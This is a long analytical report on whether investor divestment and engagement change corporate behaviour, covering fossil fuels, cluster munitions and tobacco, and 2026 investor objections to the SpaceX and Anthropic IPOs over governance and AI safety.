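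In *The effects of mutual fund decarbonization on stock prices and carbon emissions*, Rohleder, Wilkens and Zink (2022) studied actual sales rather than promises, using the holdings of 4,646 actively managed American and European funds from 2010 to 2017. Managers rarely give a reason for each sale, so the researchers inferred which ones were about carbon. Each quarter they picked the 10% of funds whose trades had most reduced their portfolios' carbon intensity, meaning emissions per dollar of company revenue. They counted what those funds sold from among their five dirtiest holdings, subtracted similar purchases by funds moving the other way, and compared the result with each share's normal trading volume. The 10% of stocks with the heaviest selling on this measure became the divested group.

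During the sale and the two years after it, divested shares lost 6.7% relative to their industries, compared with 1.4% for shares that funds sold heavily for other reasons. Over four years, the divested companies' emissions fell by 2.3%, while emissions rose by 8% at companies whose shares were under no particular selling pressure.

That comparison overstates the effect of divestment, because companies with high emissions were under pressure from climate policy whether or not anyone sold their shares. Rohleder and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only carbon-intensive companies. The divested companies cut emissions by 2.8% while the others increased theirs by 1.4%, a gap of about four percentage points instead of the ten in the first comparison.

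This is some of the best evidence that selling shares can change what companies do, but fund managers do not choose their sales at random. Cheap gas and renewable energy were taking business from coal in those years, so a manager who expected a coal-burning power company to shrink had a financial reason to sell its shares. The company's share price and emissions might have fallen even without the sale. The finding held up when the researchers tested several other explanations, including pressure from shareholders, but those tests cannot fully account for what managers knew or guessed.

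The emissions figures are rough too. Companies reported only 39% of them, and commercial data providers estimated another 55%. A company can also cut its own emissions by selling a power station to a buyer who runs it as much as before.

Rohleder and colleagues measured total emissions, while Hartzmark and Shue's finding about polluters concerned emissions per dollar of sales, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

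Funds can also reduce the emissions linked to their portfolios without any company reducing its own. The European Union's disclosure rules require funds to explain how sustainable their investments are. In *Imposing sustainability disclosure on investors*, Dai (2026) found that emissions linked to the portfolios of self-described sustainable funds fell by about 10% after the rules took effect. Most of the fall seems to have come from funds changing their holdings, with only some indication that companies had reduced their emissions.

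As in South Africa, lenders may have more influence than shareholders. Green and Vallee (2023) studied banks that had adopted policies against lending to coal companies. Companies that depended on those banks borrowed less and were more likely to close coal plants.

Oil is still the main business of most of the big oil companies. The Church of England spent years pressing them to change, then began selling its shares in them. In 2023 it excluded another 11, including Shell, BP and ExxonMobil, after concluding that none was in line with the Paris climate agreement, according to Becht's *Shareholders and Divestment Decisions* (2025).

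### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and bombs that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. A 2008 treaty bans these weapons, though the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Many European investors refuse to own shares in companies that make them.

At least two companies that investors had excluded have stopped making cluster munitions. Singapore Technologies Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made them, and the American company Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop. But Textron blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting US approval for foreign sales, and the US government had just suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia. Exclusion may have made a small product line less worth keeping, but the loss of customers is enough to explain Textron's decision.

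Production can continue after a company exits a business. In 2020 the South Korean group Hanwha moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company, which kept making the weapons.

Many investors also exclude nuclear weapons producers, but these exclusions have achieved less. Kemp and colleagues counted 24 institutions, including the Norwegian government's pension fund and the Dutch pension fund ABP, with comprehensive bans covering about $1.5 trillion of assets. Kemp and colleagues support such campaigns, and their work contributed to the University of Cambridge's decision to divest from fossil fuels, but they say the nuclear campaign has done producers comparatively little financial harm. They name no company that gave up nuclear work because of it. Producers sell to governments, which sign very long contracts and have little reason to care who owns a supplier's shares.

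### The argument from stigma

Many campaigners accept that selling shares does little financial damage. They want to make a company disreputable, so that politicians regulate it, customers avoid it and talented people don't want to work there. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in a University of Oxford report on the fossil fuel campaign, considered stigma a greater threat to the companies than the sales themselves. Campaigners had successfully lobbied for restrictive laws in almost every earlier campaign they reviewed.

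Becht and colleagues explain how stigma could also affect share prices. A few famous institutions, such as Harvard or the Vatican, might announce that they will sell for moral reasons. They own too few shares to move the price themselves, but their announcement could prompt a much larger group of investors to sell, either because those investors come to share the moral view or because they now expect new regulation. Together, these sales could lower the price.

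One study used Twitter to find the divestment announcements that spread most widely. Around the 25 most viral days, the American companies on the campaign's target list lost an average of 0.9% over three days, after adjusting for the market, for a total of $87 billion. Other heavy emitters that campaigners had not asked anyone to sell, such as airlines and cement companies, lost 0.2%. Companies with top climate ratings showed no significant loss. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements*, a study of 116 announcements between 2014 and 2019, also found a negative effect on US-listed fossil fuel companies.

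The most viral divestment announcement came from Ireland, where parliament passed a law on 12 July 2018 requiring the state investment fund to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies. People posted or shared more than 21,000 tweets about it in two days. At the end of 2017 the fund had owned 21,350 shares in Exxon Mobil, about 0.0005% of the company. Yet 40 large American fossil fuel companies lost 4.1% relative to the world stock market over seven days, or about $21 billion. Becht and colleagues suggest that investors saw the vote as a sign of tougher climate policy to come, and think it "inconceivable" that investors were reacting to the sale itself.

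Falling oil prices could explain at least part of the fall. Brent crude dropped by about 7% on 11 July, the day before the vote, after Libya said it would reopen its export terminals. The 4.1% figure adjusts for the world stock market but not for the price of oil. Becht and colleagues also found a loss of 1.7% among high emitters more broadly, which cheaper oil explains less well, so the vote may still have had some effect.

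The same doubt applies to some of the study's other cases. The largest price falls came after announcements by the Vatican, 12 large European cities and the actor Leonardo DiCaprio, according to ECGI's *Divestment more than just selling shares*, Becht's summary of an updated version of the study. If DiCaprio's pledge moved the value of the oil industry, the size of an investor's holdings hardly matters. But the same pattern would appear if some of the days when announcements went viral happened to coincide with bad news for oil.

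It is even harder to show that stigma leads to new laws. Becht and colleagues point out that many divestment pledges came before governments' net-zero commitments, and that a 2021 Irish law ended new licences for oil and gas exploration. But an act of parliament had also required Ireland's divestment. Irish politicians had already turned against fossil fuels, perhaps because voters had, and that change could have produced both laws.

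Tobacco fits the argument poorly because regulation began before divestment. The US Surgeon General's committee concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and Congress required health warnings on cigarettes the next year. Investors did not campaign against tobacco until the 1980s. They may have helped bring about some later taxes and advertising restrictions, as Kemp and colleagues believe, but the medical evidence and the early laws had done much to make tobacco disreputable by then. Governments also banned leaded petrol without any major divestment campaign, so a list of campaigns that ended in new laws doesn't show that divestment was needed.

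Campaigns can also provoke hostile laws, such as some American laws that penalise institutions for divesting from fossil fuels or require them to keep investing. Becht asks why anyone would oppose divestment if it did not work. The opposition suggests that the oil industry and its political allies consider stigma a threat, but it is not evidence that oil companies have changed what they do. Politicians can also gain votes by attacking a campaign that has little effect.

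Stigma may work better on employees than on other investors. After a staff revolt in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Kemp and colleagues cite this as a sign that technology companies are sensitive to criticism. But the pressure came from skilled workers whom Google could not easily replace, and investors played little part. The effect may not have lasted, since Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

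### Which targets were easier to move

Companies gave in most readily when doing so cost them little. American companies could leave South Africa, and Textron could stop making cluster bombs, without losing much revenue. The South African business was also too small for investors to worry about, which helps to explain why Teoh and colleagues found no effect on share prices.

| Target | What the campaign asked it to give up | Need for outside money | Government pressure | What happened |
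|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies in South Africa | A small part of their sales | Mostly low | US sanctions from 1986 | Many left, some by selling to local managers |
| Textron | One product line | Low | A treaty ban elsewhere, and trouble getting export approval | Stopped making cluster munitions |
| Coal companies | Much of the business, though power companies can switch fuels | Often high, from banks | Climate and pollution rules | Some closed plants |
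| Tobacco companies | Almost everything | Low | Taxes, warnings and advertising bans | Kept selling cigarettes |
| Large oil companies | Most of the business | Moderate | Climate rules in some countries | Mostly kept to oil and gas |

There are too few cases to tell which of these features matters most, especially as the features tend to occur together. The cases do suggest that AI developers would be difficult targets in some ways and easier ones in others.

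Frontier models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an increasingly important part of Alphabet's and Meta's. Campaigners who asked these companies to stop building such models would be asking them to give up important business, which tobacco and oil companies refused to do. Smaller requests, such as outside testing before a release or an end to one military contract, would affect their business much less.

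Kemp and colleagues think investors have most influence when a company is raising new money, as OpenAI and Anthropic have often done. In this respect the two labs look more like South Africa's borrowers in 1985, while Alphabet looks more like a tobacco company. But banks pulled out of South Africa because they feared losing their money, whereas AI investors have mostly worried about missing out on gains. Campaigners would have to persuade them to turn down investments they expect to be profitable.

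A power company can replace coal with gas or wind and still sell the same electricity. Frontier models in general are much harder to replace, and a campaign against a single lab could send that lab's customers to a rival.

Kemp and colleagues see a related difficulty in deciding whom to blame. They argue that campaigns work best with a clear villain, a good alternative to invest in, strong organisation and investors who have leverage. In their judgement, advanced AI is "mixed" on the first two, because the same companies build risky systems and do leading safety research, and "medium" on leverage. They found no investor campaign on advanced AI, but by 2026 there was at least one, with SOC Investment Group writing to pension funds.

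Investors who excluded cluster munitions could point to a 2008 treaty ban that most governments had already accepted. Governments have not banned frontier models, and they regulate AI developers much less strictly than tobacco companies, so AI campaigners would have to build support for new rules. For now, campaigners would probably have more success asking a lab that needs money to accept a specific safeguard than asking the whole industry to stop.

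## Investors who refused or sold AI shares

SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic each sought to raise a record amount in a public offering in 2026. Pension officials and campaigners asked both companies to change their plans beforehand, and one Danish pension fund refused to buy SpaceX shares, but both offerings went ahead.

### Why a refusal counts for more at an IPO

Refusing to buy new shares in an IPO can leave the company with less money to spend, but selling such shares a month later only changes who owns them.

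Banks called underwriters manage the sale. The company first publishes a prospectus, which describes its business and its risks. Its managers then pitch the company to large investors in a series of meetings called a roadshow. Investors tell the banks how many shares they want and at what price, and the banks use those orders to set the price for everyone. If orders are weak, the company can lower the price, sell fewer shares or wait.

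Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If investors' refusals to buy had pushed the price down to $75, the offering would have raised about $7.8 billion less. The same fall in the share price a week after the listing would have cost the company nothing immediately, though it might have made later fundraising more expensive.

Investors also have a better chance of changing a company's rules before it lists. The company wants them to buy its shares, and its current owners can still rewrite its charter fairly easily. Once the shares are trading, a founder with most of the votes can ignore the other shareholders.

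An investor's refusal to buy shares in an offering matters only if the banks running it need the order. When investors want many more shares than the company is selling, the banks give the refuser's portion to someone else.

### SpaceX, May and June 2026

The first public objections to the SpaceX offering concerned its accounts. On 6 May SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, asked the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to check that SpaceX's financial disclosures were reliable and its auditor independent. It also wanted the SEC to examine the company's dealings with Elon Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Financials Flagged as Concern to SEC by Advocacy Group* (2026). Reuters reported that SOC worried the IPO would expose many investors to SpaceX "unwillingly", because index funds would have to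 buy its shares.

A week later, New York City comptroller Mark Levine, New York State comptroller Thomas DiNapoli and Marcie Frost, head of the Californian fund CalPERS, wrote to Musk. The three American public pension leaders together oversee more than $1 trillion. They objected to a structure that would give Musk control of the votes and a veto over his own dismissal, and send shareholders' legal claims to private arbitration instead of court.

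New York and California pension leaders asked SpaceX for equal votes per share, or an end to the special voting shares within seven years. They also wanted a mostly independent board, a chair other than Musk, no compulsory arbitration, and independent approval of deals with his other companies, according to Reuters' *New York, California pension leaders oppose 'extreme' SpaceX control structure* (2026). They requested a meeting too. The NYC Comptroller (2026) published the demands on 14 May, before SpaceX made its prospectus public, when there was still time to change it.

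SpaceX did not answer Reuters' questions about the letter and published the prospectus on 20 May with the main provisions intact. DiNapoli then renewed the request for a meeting, as Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX* reported. In June, Levine told Bloomberg (2026) that Musk's planned control over the company was "way beyond what we've seen".

AkademikerPension, which manages about $25 billion for Danish academics, refused to buy SpaceX shares. Its written decision of 4 June, *Eksklusionsbeslutning* (2026), gives three reasons: Musk's control was permanent, no independent committee had approved his pay, and SpaceX had a poor record as an employer. The company's Starbase site in Texas had 4.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2024, six times the median for comparable space companies. In 2022, SpaceX dismissed eight employees who had criticised sexism and harassment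 at work.

The third reason was price. Even on optimistic assumptions, the fund could not justify valuing SpaceX above $1 trillion, and the company was expected to list at about $1.8 trillion. The fund's chief investment officer, Anders Schelde, said governance alone would have been enough to exclude SpaceX "in a heartbeat", according to European Pensions' *Denmark’s AkademikerPension excludes SpaceX ahead of Nasdaq debut*.

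AkademikerPension excluded SpaceX without trying engagement first, because it reasoned that pressure could not work on a company whose founder held 85% of the votes. It had already tried engagement at Tesla, another Musk company, before excluding it in 2025. The Next Web's *A Danish pension fund has blacklisted SpaceX* reported that the SpaceX exclusion also binds the outside managers who invest on the fund's behalf, and that it covers both the IPO and later purchases on the stock market.

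By contrast, PFA, another Danish pension fund, welcomed SpaceX's IPO, according to European Pensions' *PFA welcomes SpaceX IPO as Danish pension funds split on company*.

Opposition grew in the last days before the listing. SOC warned prospective buyers about the valuation, transparency and governance (Barbarino, 2026, *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*). On 9 June the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association whose members include many public pension funds, objected to the provisions still in the latest version of the filing. Its supporters included the state treasurers of Oregon, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington, according to a list from the Maryland Comptroller (2026).

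Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's sale of shares to the public. She argued that a fall in the company's value would hurt retirement accounts whose owners had "little recourse" against misconduct (Warren, 2026). A company cannot sell shares to the public until its registration takes effect, and it normally asks the SEC to bring that date forward. Warren wanted the SEC to delay doing so.

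SpaceX listed on 12 June as planned. It sold more than 555 million shares at $135 and raised about $75 billion, and the price rose 19% on the first day, according to Michigan Public (2026). Four days later SOC complained to the SEC that the company had not disclosed that xAI's co-founders had left after SpaceX bought the lab in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

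The refusals were far too small to affect the sale. If AkademikerPension had intended to put 1% of its assets into the offering, its order would have been $250 million, or 0.3% of what SpaceX raised. TechCentral.ie reported that investors ordered about four times as many shares as were available, which implies orders of around $300 billion. That figure exaggerates demand, since investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction. Still, the three American officials could have withheld $10 billion between them without leaving the banks short of buyers.

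But the three wanted better terms for shares they expected to own anyway, and SpaceX knew it, so the case is a poor test of what a large, organised refusal could achieve. It is also weak evidence about refusals over AI safety, because AkademikerPension mentioned AI only when describing SpaceX's businesses, and the pension officials concentrated on shareholders' rights.

### Anthropic, September to November 2026

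The objections to Anthropic's offering were much more directly about the dangers of AI, and the company had raised many of them itself. In June it filed confidentially for an IPO, soon after raising $65 billion from private investors. In the same week it said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

Anthropic argued that it should list because it needed the money. Daniela Amodei, its president, said the company had been "very open from day one" about how much capital AI development requires. Anthropic has long maintained that a lab worried about safety must build leading models if it wants to study their dangers and influence how competitors behave. On that view, a lab that could not afford the computing power would lose its influence to less careful rivals. Critics reply that the money pays for the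 models Anthropic warns about and pushes its competitors to spend more. Whether refusing to invest would make the world safer depends largely on which side is right, and investors can't learn that from a company's accounts.

On 16 September, SOC Investment Group urged Anthropic to delay its IPO over safety, according to *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. This was soon after Jacob Coxon resigned and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown.

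Many investors were unmoved. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reported one argument that talk of extinction could be good for sales, because companies and governments would have to buy more AI to defend themselves if people believed it was powerful enough to threaten humanity. An analyst told Axios that the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". This reasoning works only for risks that customers can pay to reduce. Spending on defensive software would not help the shareholders of a company whose own model had caused a global catastrophe.

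#### The warnings in the prospectus

US law requires a company to tell buyers about the main things that could make its shares lose value. Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, journalists wondered how its lawyers would handle the risk that its product could end civilisation. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) attempted its own version of that disclosure. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, had reported that the prospectus would list public hostility to AI and data centres among the main risks.

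In the final document, Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks" from AI. It said the technology could cause large-scale harm, and that the company might slow or stop development if it judged that the dangers exceeded the available safeguards, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026).

Lawyers have good reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over a loss the company warned them about. Such a warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks the danger is. But Anthropic's senior staff had said similar things in public when no securities law required them to.

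The sentence about slowing down may have mattered more to buyers. Anthropic had told them that it might give up profits for safety, which makes it harder for them to complain if it does. An investor worried about catastrophe could see that as a reason to buy. But the company said only that it might stop, and its managers would decide whether the danger was great enough.

#### The comptroller's letter

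Levine wrote to Dario Amodei on 14 October and asked Anthropic to pause the IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the speed of development, as Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported. He argued that if the industry needed to be more careful about how fast it developed AI, as Amodei maintained, Anthropic should be as careful about when it sold its shares, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026).

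Levine, who oversees pension funds with $330 billion of assets and more than 750,000 members, also argued that a catastrophic accident after the listing could severely damage the share price, according to *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) on the Chinese site 金融界.

New York City had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic at the time, through private funds, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *Anthropic IPO丨紐約市主計長促其暫停推進* (2026). That amount was trivial for both the city and Anthropic, so any influence Levine had came from what the city might buy later. If the city's funds had put 1% of their assets into the IPO, they would have spent $3.3 billion, about 4% of what Anthropic raised. Levine's public criticism might also have made other pension trustees more cautious.

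Anthropic responded quickly and had opened talks with Levine by 16 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), which reported no result. The talks evidently did not satisfy Levine, who repeated his warning on 2 November with more emphasis on shareholders' rights and on how far investors could influence decisions about dangerous technology.

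On 21 October, SOC wrote to the boards of Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, three of the underwriters, and asked them to postpone the offering. Underwriters are a sensible target in principle, because the sale cannot go ahead without them and buyers can sue them if the prospectus is misleading. But the banks had a strong reason to continue, because they would be paid only if Anthropic sold its shares. Their fees came to $550 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO underwriting discount hits $550 million in SEC filing* (2026). A bank that withdrew would probably have lost its portion to a competitor.

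On 10 November SOC Investment Group published a letter urging prospective investors in Anthropic's IPO to be cautious. Petitioners and protesters argued just before the listing that it was not worth "risking lives of loved ones", and critics accused the company of retreating from its promises on regulation (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*). Someone also left protest messages outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters.

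Anthropic listed the next day, 19 November. An investor who refused to buy at $83 had missed a gain of 46% by 3 December. Two weeks of trading provide almost no evidence of whether refusing was a mistake in the long run, but a pension trustee who turned down the offer might already have had to explain the decision.

### What the timing can show

Anthropic announced on 15 October, the day after the date on Levine's letter, that it would give METR "employee-level access" to assess the risks of its models. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and it has also worked with OpenAI, Google and Meta. The timing alone does not show that a large investor's threat led to this safety measure.

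Levine's letter almost certainly did not cause Anthropic's agreement with METR. Amodei had proposed in September that leading labs should admit outside auditors, and Altman and Musk had supported the idea. Anthropic presented the agreement as the first step towards keeping that promise. A company would also need time to settle what outsiders could see, how they would protect it and what they could publish. At most, the letter could have affected when Anthropic announced the agreement or how it described it.

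Investors in general may still have played a part. A company about to seek $81 billion wants to look responsible, and it could have made the September promise partly to appeal to future shareholders. It could equally have been responding to Coxon's resignation, its own employees or politicians, or simply have believed that outside audits were a good idea. All of these possible influences were present in the same few weeks, so the dates alone can't show which ones mattered. Records of when Anthropic and METR began negotiating, or evidence that the terms improved after 14 October, would be more informative.

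Levine's letter appears to have had little or no effect on the date of Anthropic's IPO. On 4 September, before SOC or Levine had asked for a delay, people familiar with the plans said that the prospectus had slipped to late September and that the company hoped to list just before the midterm elections in early November, according to Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026). By the time Levine's letter became public, the reported target was already mid-November, with the roadshow expected to start in the week of 9 November. Anthropic listed on 19 November.

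The plan slipped by about two weeks between early September and mid-October, which is when SOC made its first request. Safety concerns may have contributed, but large offerings often run late for routine reasons, such as questions from the regulator or the need to update the accounts. This one was already late before SOC said anything.

### How index funds end up buying

Investors who do nothing may still end up owning a newly listed company, because index funds have to buy whatever the index provider adds.

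Suppose a $100 billion fund tracks an index, and a new company joins the index with a weight of 1.5%. The fund sells about 1.5% of each of its existing holdings and uses the $1.5 billion to buy the new company's shares. It tries to trade as close as possible to the moment when the index changes, because any gap makes its returns differ from the index's. Other funds tracking the same index do the same at the same time.

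A company's weight in an index normally depends on its market value. Many index providers count only the shares that the public can trade, not those that founders and other insiders hold. A company that sells few of its shares to the public then enters with a small weight, which grows as insiders sell. Index funds may therefore buy more of it several times after the first purchase.

The date depends on each provider's rules, such as 15 trading days for the Nasdaq-100 or 12 months for the S&P 500. JPMorgan expected Nasdaq-100 funds to need $12 billion of Anthropic shares, equivalent to about 15% of what the company sold in its IPO, though none of the $12 billion would go to Anthropic.

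Index funds can help a company raise money before they buy any of its shares. Hedge funds and other investors in an IPO know that index funds will have to buy within weeks at the market price, so they can offer more for the shares at the start, in the hope of selling them on. A fast entry rule, which adds a newly listed company to an index soon after its IPO, therefore weakens pension funds' refusal to buy at the IPO, since the money they withhold can still go into the shares a month later through their index holdings.

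One of the main complaints about SpaceX was that index inclusion would make the company "an unavoidable holding in our portfolios", as Levine, DiNapoli and Frost told Musk. They used this to argue for better governance, but it also weakened their bargaining position. Ahead of the listing, Warren criticised index providers for "changing the rules to rush SpaceX into Americans' retirement portfolios", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on SpaceX IPO* (2026).

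The index providers can reasonably argue that an index should represent the market, and that one that left out a company worth more than $1 trillion for a year would do so badly. Its investors would also miss any early gains. A longer wait would give them time to see a few sets of accounts and let the first excitement fade, but it would not protect them from a danger that took years to appear.

AkademikerPension shows that a pension fund can refuse a company permanently if it is willing to give up matching the index. Schelde accepted that the exclusion might cause "short-term noise" in its returns compared with the market and other funds. A fund with $25 billion and its own investment staff can manage that, but it would be harder for a small pension scheme that buys a standard index fund.

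### Selling companies that are already listed

Investors who have sold listed AI companies for ethical reasons have mostly objected to what customers do with the technology. In October 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand disclosed that it had sold its holding of about $24 million in Palantir, an American company whose software helps armies, police forces and businesses analyse data. Storebrand feared that Palantir's work for Israel in the occupied Palestinian territories could make it complicit in violations of human rights and international humanitarian law.

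Palantir was then worth about $100 billion, so Storebrand was selling roughly 0.02% of it. Palantir kept its Israeli business, and its share price roughly quadrupled over the next year as demand for its AI products grew. The main purpose of the sale was to end Storebrand's connection to conduct it considered unacceptable. The sale did that, but it put no noticeable financial pressure on Palantir.

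Levine has responded to similar concerns about Palantir without selling. In February 2026 he pressed the company to commission an independent human rights inquiry, according to *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry*. Storebrand had to decide whether the conduct was bad enough to justify selling, while Levine could ask for more facts first, though this kept the city's money in the company.

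It is much harder to find a large institution that has sold shares in Alphabet, Microsoft or Nvidia because it feared an AI catastrophe. One reason is the financial cost of selling companies that make up so much of the stock market. Another is that an investor who objects to surveillance or a military contract can point to a particular customer and a body of law, whereas the fear of losing control of future systems concerns several developers at once and harm that has not happened.

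Pension funds have been selling some AI shares for a different reason, which is that they worry about having too much money in one sector. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that funds were trimming their US stocks because AI companies had come to dominate the index. If AI falls short of investors' hopes, a saver with an ordinary index fund could lose a lot of money even if the technology never harms anyone.

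A fund that holds 60% of its assets in US stocks, with 35% of that portion in AI-related companies, has 21% of its assets in AI. If it cuts its US stocks to 50% of its assets, its AI exposure falls to 17.5%. It would also be selling shares in American supermarkets, hospitals and railways, and reducing its holdings in careful and careless AI developers by the same proportion.

When a fund sells AI shares because of their price or their weight in the market, a company cannot win that money back by becoming safer. The fund would return if the shares became cheaper or made up less of the market, whatever the labs did about outside testing. Campaigners should therefore not count these sales as support for their cause, even though pension funds trimming a large position may sell far more stock than ethical investors do. A lower share price raises the cost of capital whatever the seller's motive,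 but managers cannot learn from it which conduct to change.

Some investors refuse shares for more than one reason. AkademikerPension thought SpaceX was both badly governed and at least 80% overpriced. A price below $1 trillion would have removed the fund's financial objection, but not its objections to Musk's control and the treatment of workers. An investor's motive is usually clearer from what would make it buy the shares than from the concerns listed in its press release.

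## Talking to companies: how engagement works

AkademikerPension gave up on SpaceX without talking to it. Most large investors, however, sell only after years of talks with a company, if they sell at all, and index funds have little choice but to talk.

Engagement is usually slow and undramatic. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) reproduces a 14-month example from the files of a large asset manager, without naming the manager or the company. In March 2005 the manager asked the company whether it planned to publish a report on its social and environmental conduct. In August it sent a letter describing what the report should cover. It left a voicemail in October, and in November it filed a shareholder proposal with several other investors. The company phoned in January. By March 2006 the manager was commenting on an interim report, and in May the company published it under a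 deal in which the investors withdrew their proposal.

### What an investor can threaten at each step

An investor with thousands of holdings first has to choose which companies to approach, and it usually picks those where it has a large holding, the harm is serious or the company has a reputation to lose. The manager that Dimson and colleagues studied owned on average only 0.1% of the companies it approached, and owning more did not noticeably improve its chances of success. Companies that cared about their reputations were more likely to agree to its requests. On that evidence, Google and Meta, which depend on the public, should be easier to persuade than Nvidia, which mostly sells to other companies.

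The investor then needs to ask for something outsiders can verify. A lab can agree to "take safety seriously" without doing anything. If the investor asks the lab to publish an outside evaluator's findings before each major release, anyone can see whether it has complied, and the investor knows when to increase the pressure.

The first letter and meetings are normally private. At this stage the investor can threaten little except to keep asking and to go public later. But managers have reasons to listen. The investor votes on their pay and on who sits on the board, and in private they can give way without seeming to have lost.

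Investors can gain votes by working with other investors. *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* reports that Levine, the New York City comptroller, planned to join state treasurers in pressing companies, and also to press them through the city's outside fund managers. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş 2015), a summary of the study's final version, reports that such cooperation made success more likely in the asset manager's files, particularly on environmental and social requests. But a coalition has to agree on a request, which tends to make the request milder.

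If private talks fail, the investor can criticize the company in a public statement. The threat is probably strongest before the investor carries it out. Afterwards, managers lose face if they give in, and a company that has already survived bad press has less to fear from a second statement.

A vote against a director targets an individual, and large investors use it sparingly. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's government pension fund, voted at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025. It opposed directors over environmental or social risks at only 35 companies, according to its report *Responsible investment 2025*. It publishes its votes five days before each meeting, so other shareholders can vote the same way.

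*Climate Risk Engagements* (Derrien, Garel and colleagues, 2026) found that BlackRock, the largest asset manager, was more likely to support a company's directors after raising climate change with the company, and less likely to support climate proposals from other shareholders. If the company then did nothing, BlackRock later supported fewer of its directors. Company managers who agree to a meeting therefore seem to get some goodwill before they have changed anything.

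The last step is to sell. This threat works only if the investor can leave, and Derrien and colleagues found no sign that BlackRock sold its shares in the companies it engaged with. The Norwegian fund has more freedom to sell. In 2025 it sold its shares in 58 companies because of environmental, social or governance risks and reversed 14 earlier decisions to sell, so a company that improves has some hope of winning the fund back. But all such sales since 2012 have changed the return on its shares by only about 0.01 percentage points a year, which suggests that it has mostly sold small holdings rather than companies the size of Alphabet or Nvidia. The Norwegian government also weakened the fund's threat in November 2025 by stopping it from making new exclusions on ethical grounds during a review of the rules.

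### How often engagement works

The asset manager's files contain 2,152 sequences of engagement with 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. Karakaş reports that 18% succeeded, usually after two or three contacts, and that success took nearly a year and a half on average. Requests about corporate governance succeeded 24% of the time, and environmental and social ones 13%. In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares returned 2.3% more than those of companies of similar size. The difference was 7.1% for successful engagements, and there was no measurable reaction to failed ones.

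These returns suggest that this kind of engagement does not hurt shareholders. They are weaker evidence that it helps them, because managers may agree only to the changes they expect to be profitable. One way Dimson and colleagues tested for this was to check whether better-governed companies, which should be better at picking good proposals, had higher returns. Those companies did not have higher returns, but the successes were not randomly assigned, so managers' choices could still explain some of the results.

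Very few of the requests were about issues similar to those that worry AI investors. In the 2012 version of the study, only 11 of the 2,152 sequences concerned privacy and free expression, and two of those succeeded.

The manager also decided itself what counted as success. In one example, it recorded a "milestone" when a company's founder announced a commitment to solving the company's human rights problems, which included privacy. The score did not depend on whether the company then solved them. An asset manager that talks regularly to executives can also make its record look impressive to clients by asking for things the executives already plan to do.

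Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, got round this problem by choosing at random which companies would receive a letter. They worked with a climate index firm that could write to only 300 of the 1,227 companies in its indices that had not committed to a science-based climate target, meaning one that an independent body checks against the Paris climate agreement. In February 2022, the firm's chief executive wrote to the chair of each chosen company, asking for a commitment and explaining that the company would otherwise drop out of the indices. Under the rule, described in a later presentation (Heeb and Kölbel, 2025), a company without a verified target loses weight in the index every year and reaches zero in 2030.

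A year later, 63 of the 300 companies that got a letter (21.0%) had committed, compared with 15.7% of those that didn't. The difference is statistically significant, but the likely size of the effect ranges from very small to large. Without a comparison group, an investor could have claimed 63 successes, even though about 47 of those companies would probably have committed anyway.

The index rules were already public, so the letter worked by drawing companies' attention to an existing threat. Heeb and Kölbel caution against overgeneralizing the result, because the request was affordable and backed by a credible threat of exit. They also left out 63 companies, mostly very large emitters, that a big investor coalition was already pressing.

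The evidence from BlackRock is similar. It held almost 7,000 climate engagements between 2020 and 2024. Compared with companies it did not engage, those it engaged in 2020 and 2021 became 4.4 percentage points more likely to commit to a science-based target and 20 points more likely to start answering a standard climate questionnaire. Their emissions per dollar of sales fell modestly, but their total emissions did not. BlackRock chose which companies to engage, so the comparison is less reliable than the experiment, but Derrien and colleagues found the same pattern after removing companies that Vanguard, State Street or campaign groups were also pressing.

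The Norwegian fund has tried to evaluate its own engagement more strictly than most. Of 59 companies it had asked to adopt net-zero targets, 17% (about ten) had set science-based ones. In four comparison groups that it had not engaged, the rates ranged from 2% to 16%. The apparent effect of the fund's engagement therefore ranges from large to almost none, depending on the comparison group.

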